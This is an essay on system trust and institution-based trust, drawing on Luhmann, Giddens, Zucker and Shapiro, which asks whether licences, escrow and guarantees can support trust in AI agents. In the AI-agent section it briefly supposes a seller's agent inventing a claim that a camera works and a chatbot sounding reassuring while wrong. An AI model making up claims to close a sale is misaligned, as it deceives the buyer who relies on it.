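# System trust: how institutions let people trust strangers, and whether they can do the same for AI systems

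## The problem of trusting strangers, and the terms needed to discuss it

System trust is the expectation that an impersonal arrangement such as money, law or medicine will keep working, held without knowing the people who run it. Institution-based trust is narrower. It is trust in a particular stranger because of the rules, credentials, guarantees or sanctions that apply to that stranger. A patient relies on it when she lets an unknown surgeon operate on her because a medical board licensed him. Sociologists and political scientists developed both ideas to explain how people in large societies entrust their savings, health and safety to strangers every day, mostly without much thought. The ideas are decades older than software that can bargain, place an order and pay on someone's behalf. Such software can now take the stranger's place, and it is an open question how much of the explanation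 still applies when it does.

### A purchase from a stranger

A woman wants to buy a second-hand camera, and a man in another city offers one for $600 on an online marketplace. They have never met and will probably never deal with each other again. She pays before he posts the camera, so until the parcel arrives she cannot tell whether it works or whether he ever had one.

This is the usual position of an online buyer. Pavlou and Gefen (2002) point out in *Building Effective Online Marketplaces with Institution-Based Trust* that buyers usually can't inspect the goods until the seller has the money, and that the seller knows more about the goods. The difficulty is much older than the internet. Greif (2000) describes it more generally in *The fundamental problem of exchange*: two people can make a trade that benefits both only if they recognise it as such and can commit themselves to keeping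 their side of it. The second requirement is the hard one, because once the seller has the $600, he gains nothing by posting the camera. A buyer who sees this may keep her money, and then even an honest seller loses the sale.

If she pays anyway, she trusts him. *Trust in Social Relations*, a review of the sociological research by Schilke, Reimann and Cook, defines trust as the willingness to become vulnerable to another party, on the presumption that it will act for one's good even though one does not control what it does. The buyer is the truster and the seller is the trustee. If he posted the camera before she paid, the roles would be reversed. Trust of this sort seldom extends to everything a person might do, and the buyer would not leave her child with the seller. Philosophers often write trust as a relation with three places, "A trusts B to do X", and here X is sending a working camera.

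Trustworthiness differs from trust, though people often confuse them in everyday speech. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, trust is an attitude of the truster, while trustworthiness is a property of the trustee, who is competent and willing to do what she trusts him to do. Philosophers disagree about whether he must also be willing for the right reasons, a dispute connected to the difference between trusting something and merely relying on it. Trust and trustworthiness can easily exist without each other. For example, buyers may avoid an honest seller on his first day because he has no record to show, yet trust a practised swindler.

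The buyer might also pay because she thinks well of people in general. Generalised trust is the expectation that most people, including strangers, will behave decently, and researchers usually measure it by asking whether "most people can be trusted". Schilke and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Putnam's figures for the United States, where 55 percent agreed in 1960 and 35 percent in 1988. Such figures predict poorly whether a particular buyer will pay. The survey question doesn't specify which people or what they would be trusted with, so respondents decide for themselves. Even a suspicious buyer may well pay if a third party holds her money until the camera arrives.

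The last basic term is *institution*, a lasting arrangement of roles, rules and sanctions that outlives the people who fill the roles. A court remains the same court after all its judges have retired. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* uses the term in roughly this way, but adds a caution about sanctions. The social theorist Jon Elster held that institutions must have formal punishments, but some long-standing systems of informal exchange between members of different societies have no common law and no one to enforce it. Sanctions therefore have to include disapproval and lost business as well as fines. The camera purchase depends on several institutions, including contract law, the payment system, and the marketplace's own rules on ratings and refunds.

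### Why personal acquaintance is not enough

Bachmann and Inkpen (2007) observe in *Trust and Institutions* that practitioners and much of the academic literature assume trust grows mainly out of frequent contact between individuals. That is a fair account of trust between friends and regular business partners. Schilke and colleagues describe how people judge a partner by past dealings, by how much the partner stands to lose if future dealings fall through, and by what third parties report. The camera buyer has no past dealings with the seller, expects no future ones, and has no friend in common with him.

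She could try to buy only from people she knows, but there are too few of them. Pew Research Center put the average American's whole social network at 634 ties, only a handful of them very close. Few people in a network that size will be selling a camera this month, and she doesn't know most of them well enough to say how they would behave with her $600.

Gossip extends the protection of acquaintance somewhat further, since a cheat in a small town soon finds that nobody will deal with him. *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement* (Dixit, 2003) models traders separated by geographic, economic or social distance. Honest trade brings larger gains when the partners are far apart, but distant partners meet less often, and news of cheating travels mostly among neighbours. Honesty is therefore self-enforcing only between traders who are close enough, which leaves the most valuable trades with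 the least protection. Honesty prevails everywhere only if the whole world is small, and once the world grows past that size, further growth is likely to reduce the amount of self-enforcing honesty.

Self-policing also becomes more expensive with each additional member, according to *Elite-Led and Majoritarian Institutional Reforms*, because the community has to watch its members and pass on what it learns. A legal system is expensive to set up, but beyond some size it becomes cheaper than self-policing. In Dixit's model, however, the net gain in a large society with outside enforcement is not necessarily greater than what a small self-governing community already enjoys. This suggests that enforcement repairs a problem that growth creates.

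Two papers give good evidence that strangers can trade without a state to enforce their agreements. *Institutions and Impersonal Exchange* describes the Community Responsibility System of pre-modern Europe, under which merchant communes had a collective stake in how their members behaved. It supported trade between people who did not know each other, with payment and delivery separated in time and place, and it needed neither a new reputation for every relationship nor a centralised legal system. *Social Distance and Self-Enforcing Exchange* presents a model in which large numbers of socially diverse people use signals before they trade to reduce the social distance between them, and applies it to trade between groups in precolonial Africa. Both papers give little support to the idea that personal acquaintance is enough, because the merchant relied on his partner's membership of a commune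 and the African trader relied on a signal he could recognise. The signalling argument even starts from the premise that reputation and group punishment break down in large, diverse populations.

Early online auctions soon ran into this problem, as many people paid strangers and regretted it. Complaints about the auctions to the US Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, rose from 107 in 1997 to 10,700 in 1999, according to an official whom Pavlou and Gefen quote. The number of auctions was also growing very fast, so these figures do not give a rate of fraud.

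### Trust in an institution, in a stranger and in a company

The phrase "institutional trust" has at least three meanings, and switching between them causes much confusion. Möllering (2005), in *Understanding Trust from the Perspective of Sociological Neoinstitutionalism*, separates the institution as an object of trust from the institution as a source of trust in somebody else. A company can also be an object of trust, and in commerce this is often what people mean.

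The camera buyer may trust an institution without trusting the seller. Suppose she thinks the courts are honest and contract law is sound, but the seller lives abroad and she would not sue across a border over $600. Her trust in the courts would show up in an opinion poll, but it gives her no reason to trust him.

She may instead trust the company that runs the marketplace, because she has used it for years and it has always refunded her. That trust can be enough for her to buy the camera even if she thinks the courts are useless and half the sellers are crooks. Sociologists often count business corporations among institutions, which adds to the confusion, but a company is also a party with its own interests. It can change its refund terms, be sold or go bankrupt. Kroeger's *Trusting organizations* treats organisations as objects of trust in their own right and asks how trust between persons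 carries over to them.

Or she may trust the seller because of an institution. Say he is a licensed dealer, and a licensing board strikes off dealers who cheat. She has never used this marketplace before and has a low opinion of government in general, but the licence is enough for her. Möllering's objection seems right here that an institution cannot be the source of trust in a stranger unless the truster also trusts that institution. The buyer needs some confidence in the licensing board, though not in the marketplace company, the courts or most of the state. Institution-based trust in a stranger is therefore only partly independent of trust in institutions. It requires trust in the particular arrangement behind the stranger, but a person can trust that arrangement, or a company, and still not trust the stranger.

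Pavlou and Gefen collected data that bear on this last possibility. In the winter of 2001–02, they wrote to 1,600 buyers on Amazon's auction site, of whom 274 answered. They asked separately about trust in the site's sellers as a group and about three safeguards: ratings left by other buyers, an escrow service that released the money only once the buyer was satisfied, and credit card companies' protection. Buyers who thought the ratings and escrow worked well also trusted the sellers more. Confidence in the card company made no significant difference to trust in sellers.

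Pavlou and Gefen suggest that the card companies were too removed from the marketplace to matter, and that many sellers may not have taken cards. The wording of the questions may also explain the result. The questions about escrow asked, among other things, whether it kept sellers from cheating easily, while those about cards asked only whether the company would protect the buyer if something went wrong. A buyer can be sure of a refund without trusting the seller any more. The respondents had bid in auctions 22 times on average, so the study leaves out people too wary to start bidding. And because they filled in the questionnaire only once, the study cannot establish which belief caused which.

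The later journal version of *Building Effective Online Marketplaces with Institution-Based Trust* adds trust in the company running the marketplace as a separate factor, and proposes that it also builds trust in the sellers. In both versions, "institution-based trust" means the buyer's belief that effective safeguards exist. This belief comes before trust in a stranger and may not lead to it. The term is more useful as a name for the trust in the stranger.

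### The same purchase with AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts on the world, for example by sending messages or making payments. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent. Suppose the buyer and seller of the camera each have an agent. The buyer tells hers to find a working camera for at most $600 and gives it access to her card. The seller gives his some photographs and the lowest price he will take. The agents find each other and haggle, the seller's agent states that the shutter works, and the buyer's agent pays, all without either person reading the exchange.

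An agent's behavior depends on two parties, its developer and its operator. The developer builds the AI model, the trained program from which the agent gets its abilities. The operator puts the system to use and sets its task. In the simplest version of the case, the buyer and the seller are the operators of their own agents. If the seller rented a ready-made sales agent, the firm that set it up for him would also be an operator. The two agents may have different developers or the same one, since both can run on the same model. If the seller's agent makes up the claim that the shutter is sound, the seller may have told it to say whatever sells, or he may have told it to be honest and the fault may lie in how the developer trained the model.

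The buyer is now vulnerable to both agents. Her own could overspend or buy the wrong thing, and the seller's could mislead hers. She is still the truster, at least as far as the money goes, because the $600 her agent decides to spend is hers. It is much less clear who the trustee is. It could be the man in the other city, his agent, the firm that set the agent up or the company that built the model, and she may have reason to trust some of these and not others. Liking the company behind an agent is trust in the company, but institution-based trust in the agent would require a rule or guarantee that covers what the agent does.

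The standard definitions are of limited help because scholars wrote them with people in mind. Schilke and colleagues limit their review to relations between human beings, excluding trust in pets and objects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers would accept talk of trust in groups, governments or robots only so far as such trust shares important features with trust between people. *Social Institutions* also describes the roles in an institution as filled by human beings.

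### The theorists and the question

Most of the theory comes from six writers, all sociologists except Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist. Niklas Luhmann introduced the idea of system trust and used money as a leading example. Anthony Giddens wrote about trust in what he called abstract systems, such as money and expert knowledge, and examined where lay people meet the systems' representatives. Lynne Zucker traced how institutions came to produce trust in the United States between 1840 and 1920. Susan Shapiro studied the people and organizations that control trustees on behalf of others, and asked who controls those controllers. Fukuyama emphasized the norms a community shares and how wide a circle of people they cover. Piotr Sztompka treated trust as a part of a society's culture that experience strengthens or weakens.

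None of them had to ask whether the trustee was a person, but the camera purchase shows that this can matter a great deal. Bad ratings hurt the seller if he plans to sell again under the same name. The threat of losing a licence influences him if he needs it to earn a living, and a court can make him pay only if someone can find him and he owns something. These institutional mechanisms seem to presuppose a trustee with certain features, which people have so reliably that nobody needed to spell them out. When the seller is an AI agent, we have to ask which features the mechanisms depend on and whether AI systems have them.

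## Trust in impersonal systems: Luhmann and Giddens

The woman buying the camera has to decide whether to trust the seller, but she takes it for granted that the dollar will keep its value. The sale depends on that, yet she probably could not name anyone responsible for keeping the dollar stable. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann set out to explain this kind of expectation. In *Trust and Power*, whose part on trust first appeared in German in 1968, Luhmann (2017) started from what trust does for people who have to act, and left out moral judgments about trusting. His editors, Christian Morgner and Michael King, note that social scientists hardly discussed trust at the time.

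### Too many possible futures

Luhmann's premise was that the future always holds far more possibilities than can become real, a problem he called complexity. If a man wants to open a bakery, his lender could go under, the currency could collapse, a supplier could sell him contaminated flour, or his business partner could empty the account. If he gave every possibility equal weight, he would never sign a lease.

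He can predict some of it, but *Trust as a Social Reality* (Lewis and Weigert, 1985), which builds on Luhmann's work, argues that prediction alone would not be enough. Even if every event had a knowable cause, nobody has the time and resources to work out all the events that bear on a single plan. So the baker treats most bad outcomes, including his partner emptying the account, as if their probability were zero, although these remain possible, and plans around the few others. To trust, in Lewis and Weigert's words, is "to live as if certain rationally possible futures will not occur." Luhmann wrote of pruning the future to fit the present.

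Distrust would also simplify the baker's week. If he took his partner for a thief, he would know to count the till every night and require two signatures for each payment. Frederiksen (2017), in the encyclopedia article *Trust*, explains that Luhmann considered trust more efficient because distrust takes so much work. This claim is only about effort. Trusting a dishonest partner would also save the baker work, but he could lose his money.

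The baker has reasons to trust this partner, whom he has known for ten years, but they never amount to proof. Luhmann said that trust goes beyond the available information. In a village, people got much of that information by knowing each other. Georg Simmel, a sociologist who wrote about trust and money around 1900, had already noticed that people in modern societies deal with many more people and know only a little about each. Luhmann concluded that people increasingly trust systems rather than other people. The baker knows nothing about the lender's staff or the chemists who test flour, so he simply expects banking and food inspection to work. As Frederiksen puts it, the system absorbs and hides the complexity, and people need only consider whether the system performs.

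Lewis and Weigert give two examples. Shoppers buy an appliance from a clerk they have never met because a corporation offers a warranty, and people sell houses to strangers because the state will enforce the contract. The seller's trust in the buyer is institution-based and rests on system trust in contract law.

Personal trust has a protection that system trust lacks. If the baker's partner cheats him, it will hurt them both, and that prospect helps keep the partner honest even when cheating would be profitable. Nobody has that kind of emotional bond with contract law, and Luhmann thought system trust rests instead on appearances and lasts while everything seems to be in order. Lewis and Weigert adopt this view, but they also describe public fury at doctors who performed unnecessary surgery on elderly people to collect payments from Medicare, the American public insurance scheme. People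 who had merely noted that medicine seemed in order would hardly react like that, so Luhmann probably understated the emotion in system trust a little.

### What a person expects of a banknote

A shopkeeper sells groceries to a man she has never seen before, and he pays with a $20 note. If he had offered a signed promise to pay her on Friday, she would have wanted to know who he was, where he lived and whether he had any money. She asks none of this when he hands her the note, because a genuine note is worth $20 even if he is a swindler.

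A shopkeeper who accepts a banknote expects it to be worth its face value because a government has certified it. She also expects other people to accept it from her later at the same value. Frederiksen finds both expectations in Simmel's work on money. The second is about people in general, including her wholesaler, her landlord and whoever they pay in turn. She will never meet most of these people and doesn't know their motives. Luhmann therefore wrote, in a passage that Möllering quotes, that someone who trusts in the value of money "places his trust in that function, not in people".

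She needs no knowledge of the issuer because what matters to her is whether the next person will accept the note, and she finds this out easily, several times a day, by spending money. System trust grows through such repeated confirmation. Her beliefs about who prints banknotes can be quite false without harming her. She also assumes that specialists check for forgeries and monitor the money supply. On Luhmann's account, she has to trust only these controls, not the whole impenetrable system. Susan Shapiro later pointed out that the people who run the controls need controlling as well, which threatens an endless regress, but Luhmann did not see one.

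The shopkeeper doesn't need to know about the issuer, but the issuer still matters. Simmel tied trust in money to public confidence in the government behind it. If that government printed money without restraint, prices would rise and she would soon want to know who was responsible.

A shopkeeper who accepts banknotes expects to be able to spend them, and this expectation is sound only if other people share it. She could still spend the notes if she alone thought them worthless, but she would be foolish to accept one after hearing that every other shop in town had begun refusing them, even if she thought the government sound. Luhmann called this "trust in trust", and Lewis and Weigert take it as a reason to treat trust as a property of groups and relationships rather than as an individual's state of mind. They criticise psychologists and political scientists for measuring only the individual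 attitude.

Lewis and Weigert seem right about money, but other systems depend less on what everyone else thinks. An antibiotic, for example, works whether or not other people believe in it. Lewis and Weigert also expect people to lose trust in one another as trust in their common institutions declines. They infer this from theory, in the tradition of the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, and Luhmann's later essay gives some reason to doubt that a loss of trust in institutions leads so directly to a loss of trust between people.

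### Confidence and trust

Luhmann (2000), in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, first published in 1988, drew a new distinction between confidence and trust. A person has *confidence* when she expects things to go well and considers no alternative. For example, people leave the house each morning without a weapon and go for a Sunday walk without thinking that a car might leave the road and hit them. A person *trusts* when she could do otherwise but goes ahead even though others may disappoint her. Luhmann's examples are buying a used car and leaving a babysitter alone in one's home.

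Confidence and trust differ in how a person reacts to disappointment. The walker blames the driver, while the parent blames the babysitter but also regrets hiring her. Luhmann added that trust arises only where the possible damage may be greater than the advantage sought, since otherwise the decision is a matter of calculation. The distinction doesn't depend on how likely the damage is, so a very safe choice can call for trust, and a person can have confidence in something quite dangerous.

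Whether people have trust or confidence therefore depends on how they see their situation. An election may turn confidence in politicians into trust, at least for voters whose party wins, but that trust turns back into confidence when people come to think that voting changes nothing. A visit to the doctor can involve either. Money requires both, because people don't decide whether to take part in a money economy but do decide whether to save and where to invest.

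Luhmann also argues in the essay that taking part in the economy or in politics requires confidence rather than trust, because nobody can opt out of either. Most of what he had called system trust twenty years earlier he would now call confidence. The term "system trust" has stayed in use, whether or not people can opt out of the system.

The distinction between confidence and trust is useful mainly because people react differently when each is lost. Those who lack confidence in a system feel alienated and complain, and may eventually retreat into small local worlds or fundamentalist attitudes. This may not affect the system immediately. Those who lack trust stop doing things such as seeing a doctor promptly or investing. Luhmann mentions wealthy Brazilians who put their money into superfluous apartment buildings for other wealthy Brazilians instead of industry. If enough people hold back,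 the system can shrink below the size it needs to sustain itself, which gives everyone less reason for confidence and may create a vicious circle.

Luhmann did not think the circle was inevitable. People who think poorly of banks or bureaucracies in general often report that their own bank serves them well and their own doctor is careful, and such experiences may protect the larger system. He also conceded that a conceptual distinction is not yet an empirical theory. His account of the two kinds of loss is plausible, but someone would still have to show that the losses follow these separate courses.

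### A passenger, a depositor and an applicant

A woman travelling from London to Edinburgh can fly or take the train. If she considers both and flies, she trusts, because she accepts a chance of dying to save a few hours. The man in the next seat flies every week and hasn't thought about the train in years. By Luhmann's definition he has only confidence, even though he could still take the train. In Luhmann's terms, a crash is a *risk* for the passenger who chose to fly, but a *danger* for a family living under the flight path, because it comes from outside and not from their own decision. The example fits the theory fairly well, but it also shows that the theory cannot classify people from their behaviour alone.

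The depositor's position is mixed, because she needs a bank account to receive her salary but can choose the bank. If her bank fails, she will regret her choice, and if the currency collapses, she will blame the government. If the state guarantees her whole deposit, her possible loss becomes small, so by Luhmann's own condition she no longer needs to trust a bank to choose it and can simply compare interest rates and opening hours. She now expects her money to be safe because of the state, which she did not choose. A strong enough guarantee can evidently replace trust in the party it covers.

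The third person applies to rent a flat. The landlord buys ratings from a firm whose software scores applicants on records she has never seen. She didn't choose the software, and she can't avoid it if every landlord in the city uses it, so at most she has confidence in it rather than trust. If she doesn't know the software exists, she doesn't even have confidence, because she has no expectations about it. The landlord does trust the product, because he chose it and may come to regret that choice.

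Depositors who lose trust in a bank take their money out, and passengers who lose trust in an airline book with another one, which the airline soon notices. The applicant can only withdraw her application, which leaves her without a flat. She can be unhappy and complain, which is about all Luhmann thought people without confidence in a system could do. The firm that sells the ratings will notice if landlords lose trust in them, but landlords may be content with software that treats some applicants unfairly.

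### Habit and resignation

The applicant fills in the form anyway, and to an observer she looks just like someone who trusts the system. Perhaps much of what is called system trust is only habit or resignation.

According to Frederiksen, Luhmann saw trust in systems as a type of indifference. Luhmann wrote that people take part in the large systems because "such is life", and that there is no rational basis for accepting what they cannot avoid. Anthony Giddens also thought that commitment to a system is often passive acceptance of circumstances. Möllering adds that people may trust because everyone around them does and it is normal, and he discusses the possibility that some are only keeping up a façade.

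Habit and resignation need to be distinguished, however. A man who takes tap water for granted still expects it to be clean, and would be shocked if it made him ill. Because his habit includes that expectation, it is reasonable to count it as system trust. A resigned person may expect the system to treat her badly and use it because she must. She depends on the system but does not trust it. The two behave alike until there is an alternative, and then the resigned person is likely to leave. The number of people who use a system is therefore poor evidence of how many trust it, particularly where they have no alternative.

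### Giddens on abstract systems

In *The Consequences of Modernity*, first published in 1990, Giddens (2016) approached trust through a larger question about how dealings between people in modern life become detached from the places where those people live. He called this process *disembedding*, which lifts social relations out of their local setting and rearranges them across long stretches of time and space. Two mechanisms cause it, and both Giddens and later writers call them abstract systems.

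*Symbolic tokens* are media of exchange that people can pass around regardless of who holds them. Money is the main example. Following the economist John Maynard Keynes, Giddens traces it back to debt. A bank's acknowledgement of a debt could replace goods as payment in a trade, but it remained a private debt until a state guaranteed its value and made it a standard means of payment. State backing distinguishes the shopkeeper's $20 note from the customer's promise to pay on Friday. Money allows one party to deliver today and another to pay next year from a different continent. Most money now exists as figures in a computer rather than as coins or notes.

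*Expert systems* are systems of technical accomplishment or professional expertise that organise large parts of the surroundings in which people live. (They are unrelated to the rule-based AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s that had the same name.) Most people consult a lawyer, an architect or a doctor only now and then, but they constantly depend on what such experts know. A man sitting in his living room relies on whoever calculated the load on the ceiling and whoever wrote the rules for the wiring, although he has never spoken to any of them.

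Giddens held that both mechanisms depend on trust, which people place in abstract capacities rather than in individuals. People who use money trust "money as such" more than they trust the people they trade with. He also thought that trust in modern institutions rests on a vague and partial understanding of the knowledge behind them. He and Luhmann largely agree on these points, but Giddens rejected the framework in which Luhmann treated money, power and other media as the same type of thing.

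Luhmann and Giddens differ on the role of the people who represent a system. According to Möllering, experts matter to Luhmann mainly because they maintain the controls, while for Giddens they bring the system to life. Giddens called trust in a system a *faceless commitment*. At *access points*, lay people meet representatives who give the system a face. *Facework* is what these representatives do to show that the system deserves trust. Kroeger has since revised the idea to explain trust in organisations.

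### A patient and her doctor

Suppose a woman with high blood pressure sees a doctor for the first time. She cannot judge whether the drug he is considering works. The evidence comes from clinical trials she has not read, and other people made the tablets and set the rules for testing them. Before she enters the room, her commitment to all of this is faceless, because she has met none of the people involved.

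In the room, the patient can judge how the doctor behaves. The doctor has read her notes, measures her blood pressure twice, asks what else she takes and doesn't hurry her. Giddens observed that system representatives design such performances carefully to quiet doubts about whether the system works. Patients would soon leave a surgeon who looked bewildered by his own instruments, even if his results were good. The meeting also reminds the patient that there are people behind the system and gives her a particular person to trust. According to Frederiksen, the core of Giddens's view is that people need faith in how a system works, and that their trust in the person at the access point supports that faith.

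She takes the prescription to a pharmacist she does not know and swallows a tablet made in a factory whose location she does not know either. Her trust in one doctor helps her rely on a long series of strangers. If her blood pressure falls and the doctor remembers her at the next visit, her trust in medicine probably grows a little. Trust can also fall at the access point. If the doctor dismisses her concerns, she may lose trust in medicine as well as in him, and she may skip the next check-up. Luhmann meant this kind of withdrawal when he wrote that lack of trust prevents early medication.

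From meeting her doctor, the patient can learn something about his attention and perhaps his competence, but almost nothing about the clinical trials. Whether he is courteous or rude doesn't show whether the drug he prescribes works. This is a weakness of access points as a basis for trust, since she can see the facework but not the knowledge on which her health depends. If Giddens described the mechanism correctly, good manners can sustain trust in bad medicine. Luhmann noted that trust and confidence are also sensitive to symbolic events, and that news of scientists faking data to publish spectacular results may cause a sudden collapse. A doctor's good manners would do little to prevent it.

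Theorists also disagree about what she trusts when she trusts medicine. Piotr Sztompka, in Frederiksen's account, holds that trust in a system is always ultimately trust in the people behind it, because its procedures are only as good as the staff who follow them. Luhmann would answer that she doesn't know these people and has no expectations of any one of them. Luhmann's view fits the banknote better and Sztompka's fits the doctor's surgery, so there may be no single answer for every system.

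### The leap of faith

The patient has to stop checking at some point, no matter how many checks the doctor is subject to. Möllering regards this as the essential part of trust. Institutions supply rules, roles and routines that people take for granted, and these make trust much easier. They cannot guarantee anything, because the people in them remain free to bend the rules or cheat. Parents don't fret about putting a child on the school bus each morning because it is routine, but the driver could still depart from that routine. Trust therefore requires what Möllering calls *suspension*, which means treating the remaining uncertainty as if it were resolved.

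Möllering takes the idea from Simmel, who distinguished trust from weak inductive knowledge, such as a farmer's expectation that his field will bear grain because it has in earlier years. Trust in money or in a person contains something more, which Simmel found hard to describe and compared to religious faith. The truster can give reasons, but they don't fully explain the trust. Giddens likewise wrote of a leap to commitment, and thought that people acquire the capacity for it as infants, when a parent goes away and comes back. Möllering also draws on the philosopher William James, who defended a right to believe without conclusive evidence, provided that the belief is a real possibility for the person who holds it. The patient sincerely believes that the tablets will help her, and she acts on that belief.

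Suspension offers a way out of the regress that worried Shapiro, in which every doubt about a control leads to a demand for another control, without end. In Möllering's view, the truster chooses between accepting the assurance she already has and looking for more. System trust exists once she accepts it. This improves on Luhmann, who did not say where the checking stops, but it leaves open whether she has stopped in a sensible place.

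It is harder to tell how much the leap explains. Möllering argues that if institutions or rational thought could make suspension unnecessary, trust would be a pointless category. That makes the leap part of what he means by trust, so no observation of trusting people could show it to be missing. An economist would reply that the patient has simply weighed the effort of further inquiry against its likely benefit and decided against it. Möllering thinks this sort of reply explains trust away. Someone who swallows a tablet every morning without a thought does not seem to be leaping at all, which is perhaps why Giddens allowed that commitment is often passive. The leap is most plausible when something has disturbed the routine, for instance when the patient has just read about a drug recall and takes her tablet anyway.

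### Where AI would fit

Applying Luhmann's and Giddens's ideas to AI means inferring from their definitions. Under those definitions, AI could be a new abstract system, a component of the existing ones, or a substitute for the person at the access point.

An AI system comes closer to what Giddens calls an expert system than to a symbolic token, which it clearly isn't, since its answers don't pass from hand to hand at a fixed value. Giddens's term "expert system" covers technical accomplishment as well as professional expertise, and people already depend on AI models whose workings they understand vaguely at best. But the patient's trust in medicine extends beyond a tool to medical schools, licensing and a profession whose members check one another, and it took a long time to grow. The shopkeeper can rely on her experience of money because today's dollar behaves like yesterday's. Someone who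 has had a year of good answers from an AI model has experience of one company's product, and the company may replace the model next month. Her trust is often in that company. Some writers nevertheless treat AI itself as an institution, and the comparison with medicine would be much stronger if common standards and controls came to cover the whole field.

Where AI works inside an established system, less changes for the lay person. If a hospital uses software to help read X-rays, the patient may never hear of it, and it is still medicine that she trusts. Luhmann thought systems normally keep their complexity out of sight like this. The hospital and its regulators have to make sure that the controls she takes for granted work for the software as they did for the radiologist. If the controls don't work, she may go on trusting for some time, since everything still seems to be in order. The applicant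 for the flat is in a similar position, except that the system she faces doesn't exist for her benefit.

AI at the access point is the difficult case. If the woman with high blood pressure describes her symptoms to a chatbot, it may ask sensible questions, explain the tablets patiently and never hurry her. For Luhmann, system trust needs mainly the appearance of good order and continued good results, and a machine can in principle provide both. For Giddens, meeting the doctor also reminded her that there were trustworthy people behind the system and gave her a person to whom she could commit herself. The chatbot can imitate the doctor's manner, but nobody in the room has made a commitment to her. Her impression of the chatbot would also be even weaker evidence than her impression of the doctor, because a model can sound just as fluent and reassuring when its advice is wrong as when it is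 right. The chatbot might therefore maintain her trust in medicine quite well while giving her less reason for it.

The seller's agent in the camera purchase fits none of these three descriptions very well. To the buyer it is another stranger, not a system she generally depends on or a representative of the marketplace or the law.

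## How institutions produce trust: Zucker and Shapiro

In the 1980s, Lynne Zucker and Susan Shapiro examined where licences, audits and guarantees come from, and how these make it sensible to deal with a particular stranger. Luhmann and Giddens explained how people come to rely on money or medicine as a whole, but said less about these questions.

### Three sources of trust

Zucker's theory, set out in *Production of Trust* (1986), sorts trust by its source. A grocer in a small Ohio town in 1840, for example, might have to decide whether to let a farmer take flour now and pay after the harvest. If the farmer has bought on credit for six years and always paid, the grocer has *process-based trust* in him, which comes from past exchange. The grocer can also get this kind of trust secondhand, from the farmer's good reputation with other shopkeepers in town.

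If the farmer arrived last month, there is no such record. The grocer may still give him credit because their families come from the same part of Germany and they speak the same dialect. This is *characteristic-based trust*, which comes from shared social characteristics. People who grew up alike tend to have the same idea of what a debtor owes, so they don't need to spell it out. An honest farmer from somewhere else can do little to earn this kind of trust, because it depends on his origins.

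Zucker's remaining source of trust is institutions. Two strangers will sometimes deal with each other because a mutual friend vouches for both, and Bachmann and Inkpen compare institution-based trust to this, with an impersonal arrangement in place of the friend. Zucker distinguished two forms. Some arrangements attach to a person or firm, such as an accountant's certificate. Others, such as an escrow account, protect the transaction whoever takes part. Both can work between people with no common past or background. Both can also be bought, so the farmer could pay for an examination or a bond, though not for six years of honest dealing. Zucker wrote of markets in which firms produce trust for money.

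The categories overlap. Shapiro (1987), in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, recalls Max Weber's description of Protestant sects in America, which investigated a candidate's morals, put him on probation and held a ballot before admitting him. His certificate of membership then got him credit everywhere, even from strangers outside the sect. Membership is a shared characteristic to a fellow member, but to a shopkeeper of another faith it works much more like a professional licence.

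### The United States from 1840 to 1920

Zucker argued that personal dealings and common background stopped producing enough trust for the American economy between 1840 and 1920. Shapiro summarizes the causes as a population made more varied by immigration and internal migration, trade across greater social and geographic distances, and the rapid growth, failure and turnover of businesses.

Migration weakened both older sources of trust. When the grocer's customer of six years moved to Iowa, nobody there knew how reliably he had paid, and the grocer had a stranger in his place. Immigration made the stranger less likely to share the grocer's language or religion. According to the census, in 1850 about one in ten US residents had been born abroad, and in 1890 about one in seven had. Many immigrants still trusted one another because of a common background, but that was little help to a Swedish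 farmer who needed a loan from a Yankee banker.

Unstable firms damaged trust in a different way, because a record of past dealings is useful only while both parties survive. A Philadelphia merchant might order from the same wholesaler for ten years and learn that it always shipped what it promised. If the wholesaler then failed or changed owners, most of what he had learned became useless.

In Zucker's account, several kinds of formal structure took over. One was the credential. In 1896 New York passed the first American law to license certified public accountants, and by the early 1920s every state had one. A lender in Boston could give some weight to the accounts of a company in Cleveland without knowing anyone who worked there. Another was the bureaucratic firm, with written rules, fixed duties and supervisors. Its customers deal with whoever holds the post that day. Its owner can hire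 people whose families he doesn't know, because the rules and the supervisors make their work more predictable.

Banks, insurers and other financial intermediaries spread as well. A saver who deposits money in a bank doesn't have to judge the farmer who borrows it, because the bank does this for her and owes her the money even if the farmer doesn't repay. Government regulation grew in the same decades. In 1887 Congress created a commission to regulate the railways, and in 1906 it banned adulterated food and drugs in interstate trade. People still trusted friends and neighbours, but a growing share of business no longer depended on that trust.

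### The evidence for Zucker's history

Zucker could not survey Americans in 1880 about whether most people can be trusted, so she inferred how they came to trust one another from historical records of migration, business failure and the growth of formal structures. The records support the claim that the older sources of trust came under strain while the new structures grew, but it is an inference that those structures produced trust. This problem affects all research on trust in the period, and Wellander and Sanandaji (2020) devote *Tracing the Historic Roots of Generalized Trust* to the difficulty of measuring trust in the past.

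The new structures may have had other causes. Railways and machinery favoured large firms whether or not anyone trusted them. Professions may want licences to keep out competitors, and Shapiro notes that trustees adopt industry-wide controls partly to create or preserve a monopoly. If so, the number of licensed accountants could rise without any change in how much people trusted accounts.

Some historians would object to the starting point. *Selling Trust in the Oyster Cellars of Antebellum America* argues that Americans in the decades before the Civil War were learning new ways to trust in business, in politics and at home, and it rejects the picture of the period as an age of deceit and fear. It cites research on business networks and credit reporting. This fits Zucker's claim that new institutions appeared, since a credit report is a good example of trust for sale, but it suggests that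 personal networks were growing alongside the institutions rather than giving way to them.

Migration may also help people trust strangers. Macy and Sato (2002), in *Trust, cooperation, and market formation in the U.S. and Japan*, start from laboratory and survey findings that Americans trust strangers more readily than Japanese people do. In their computer simulations, people who seldom moved rarely met strangers and so remained parochial. They suggest that higher mobility may explain the American result. A simulation can show only that this explanation is possible, but it weakens the assumption that migration simply destroys trust and leaves institutions to replace it.

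In any case, that assumption is missing a step. Henry Farrell, in *The Political Economy of Trust*, criticises Robert Putnam for explaining social norms by their benefits without showing how those benefits cause the norms. The same criticism could apply to a crude version of Zucker's history, in which institutions appear because the economy needs them. Shapiro better explains how the need produces the institutions. A trustee who can reassure nervous customers takes business from one who cannot, so people have a reason to create and sell credentials, inspections and guarantees.

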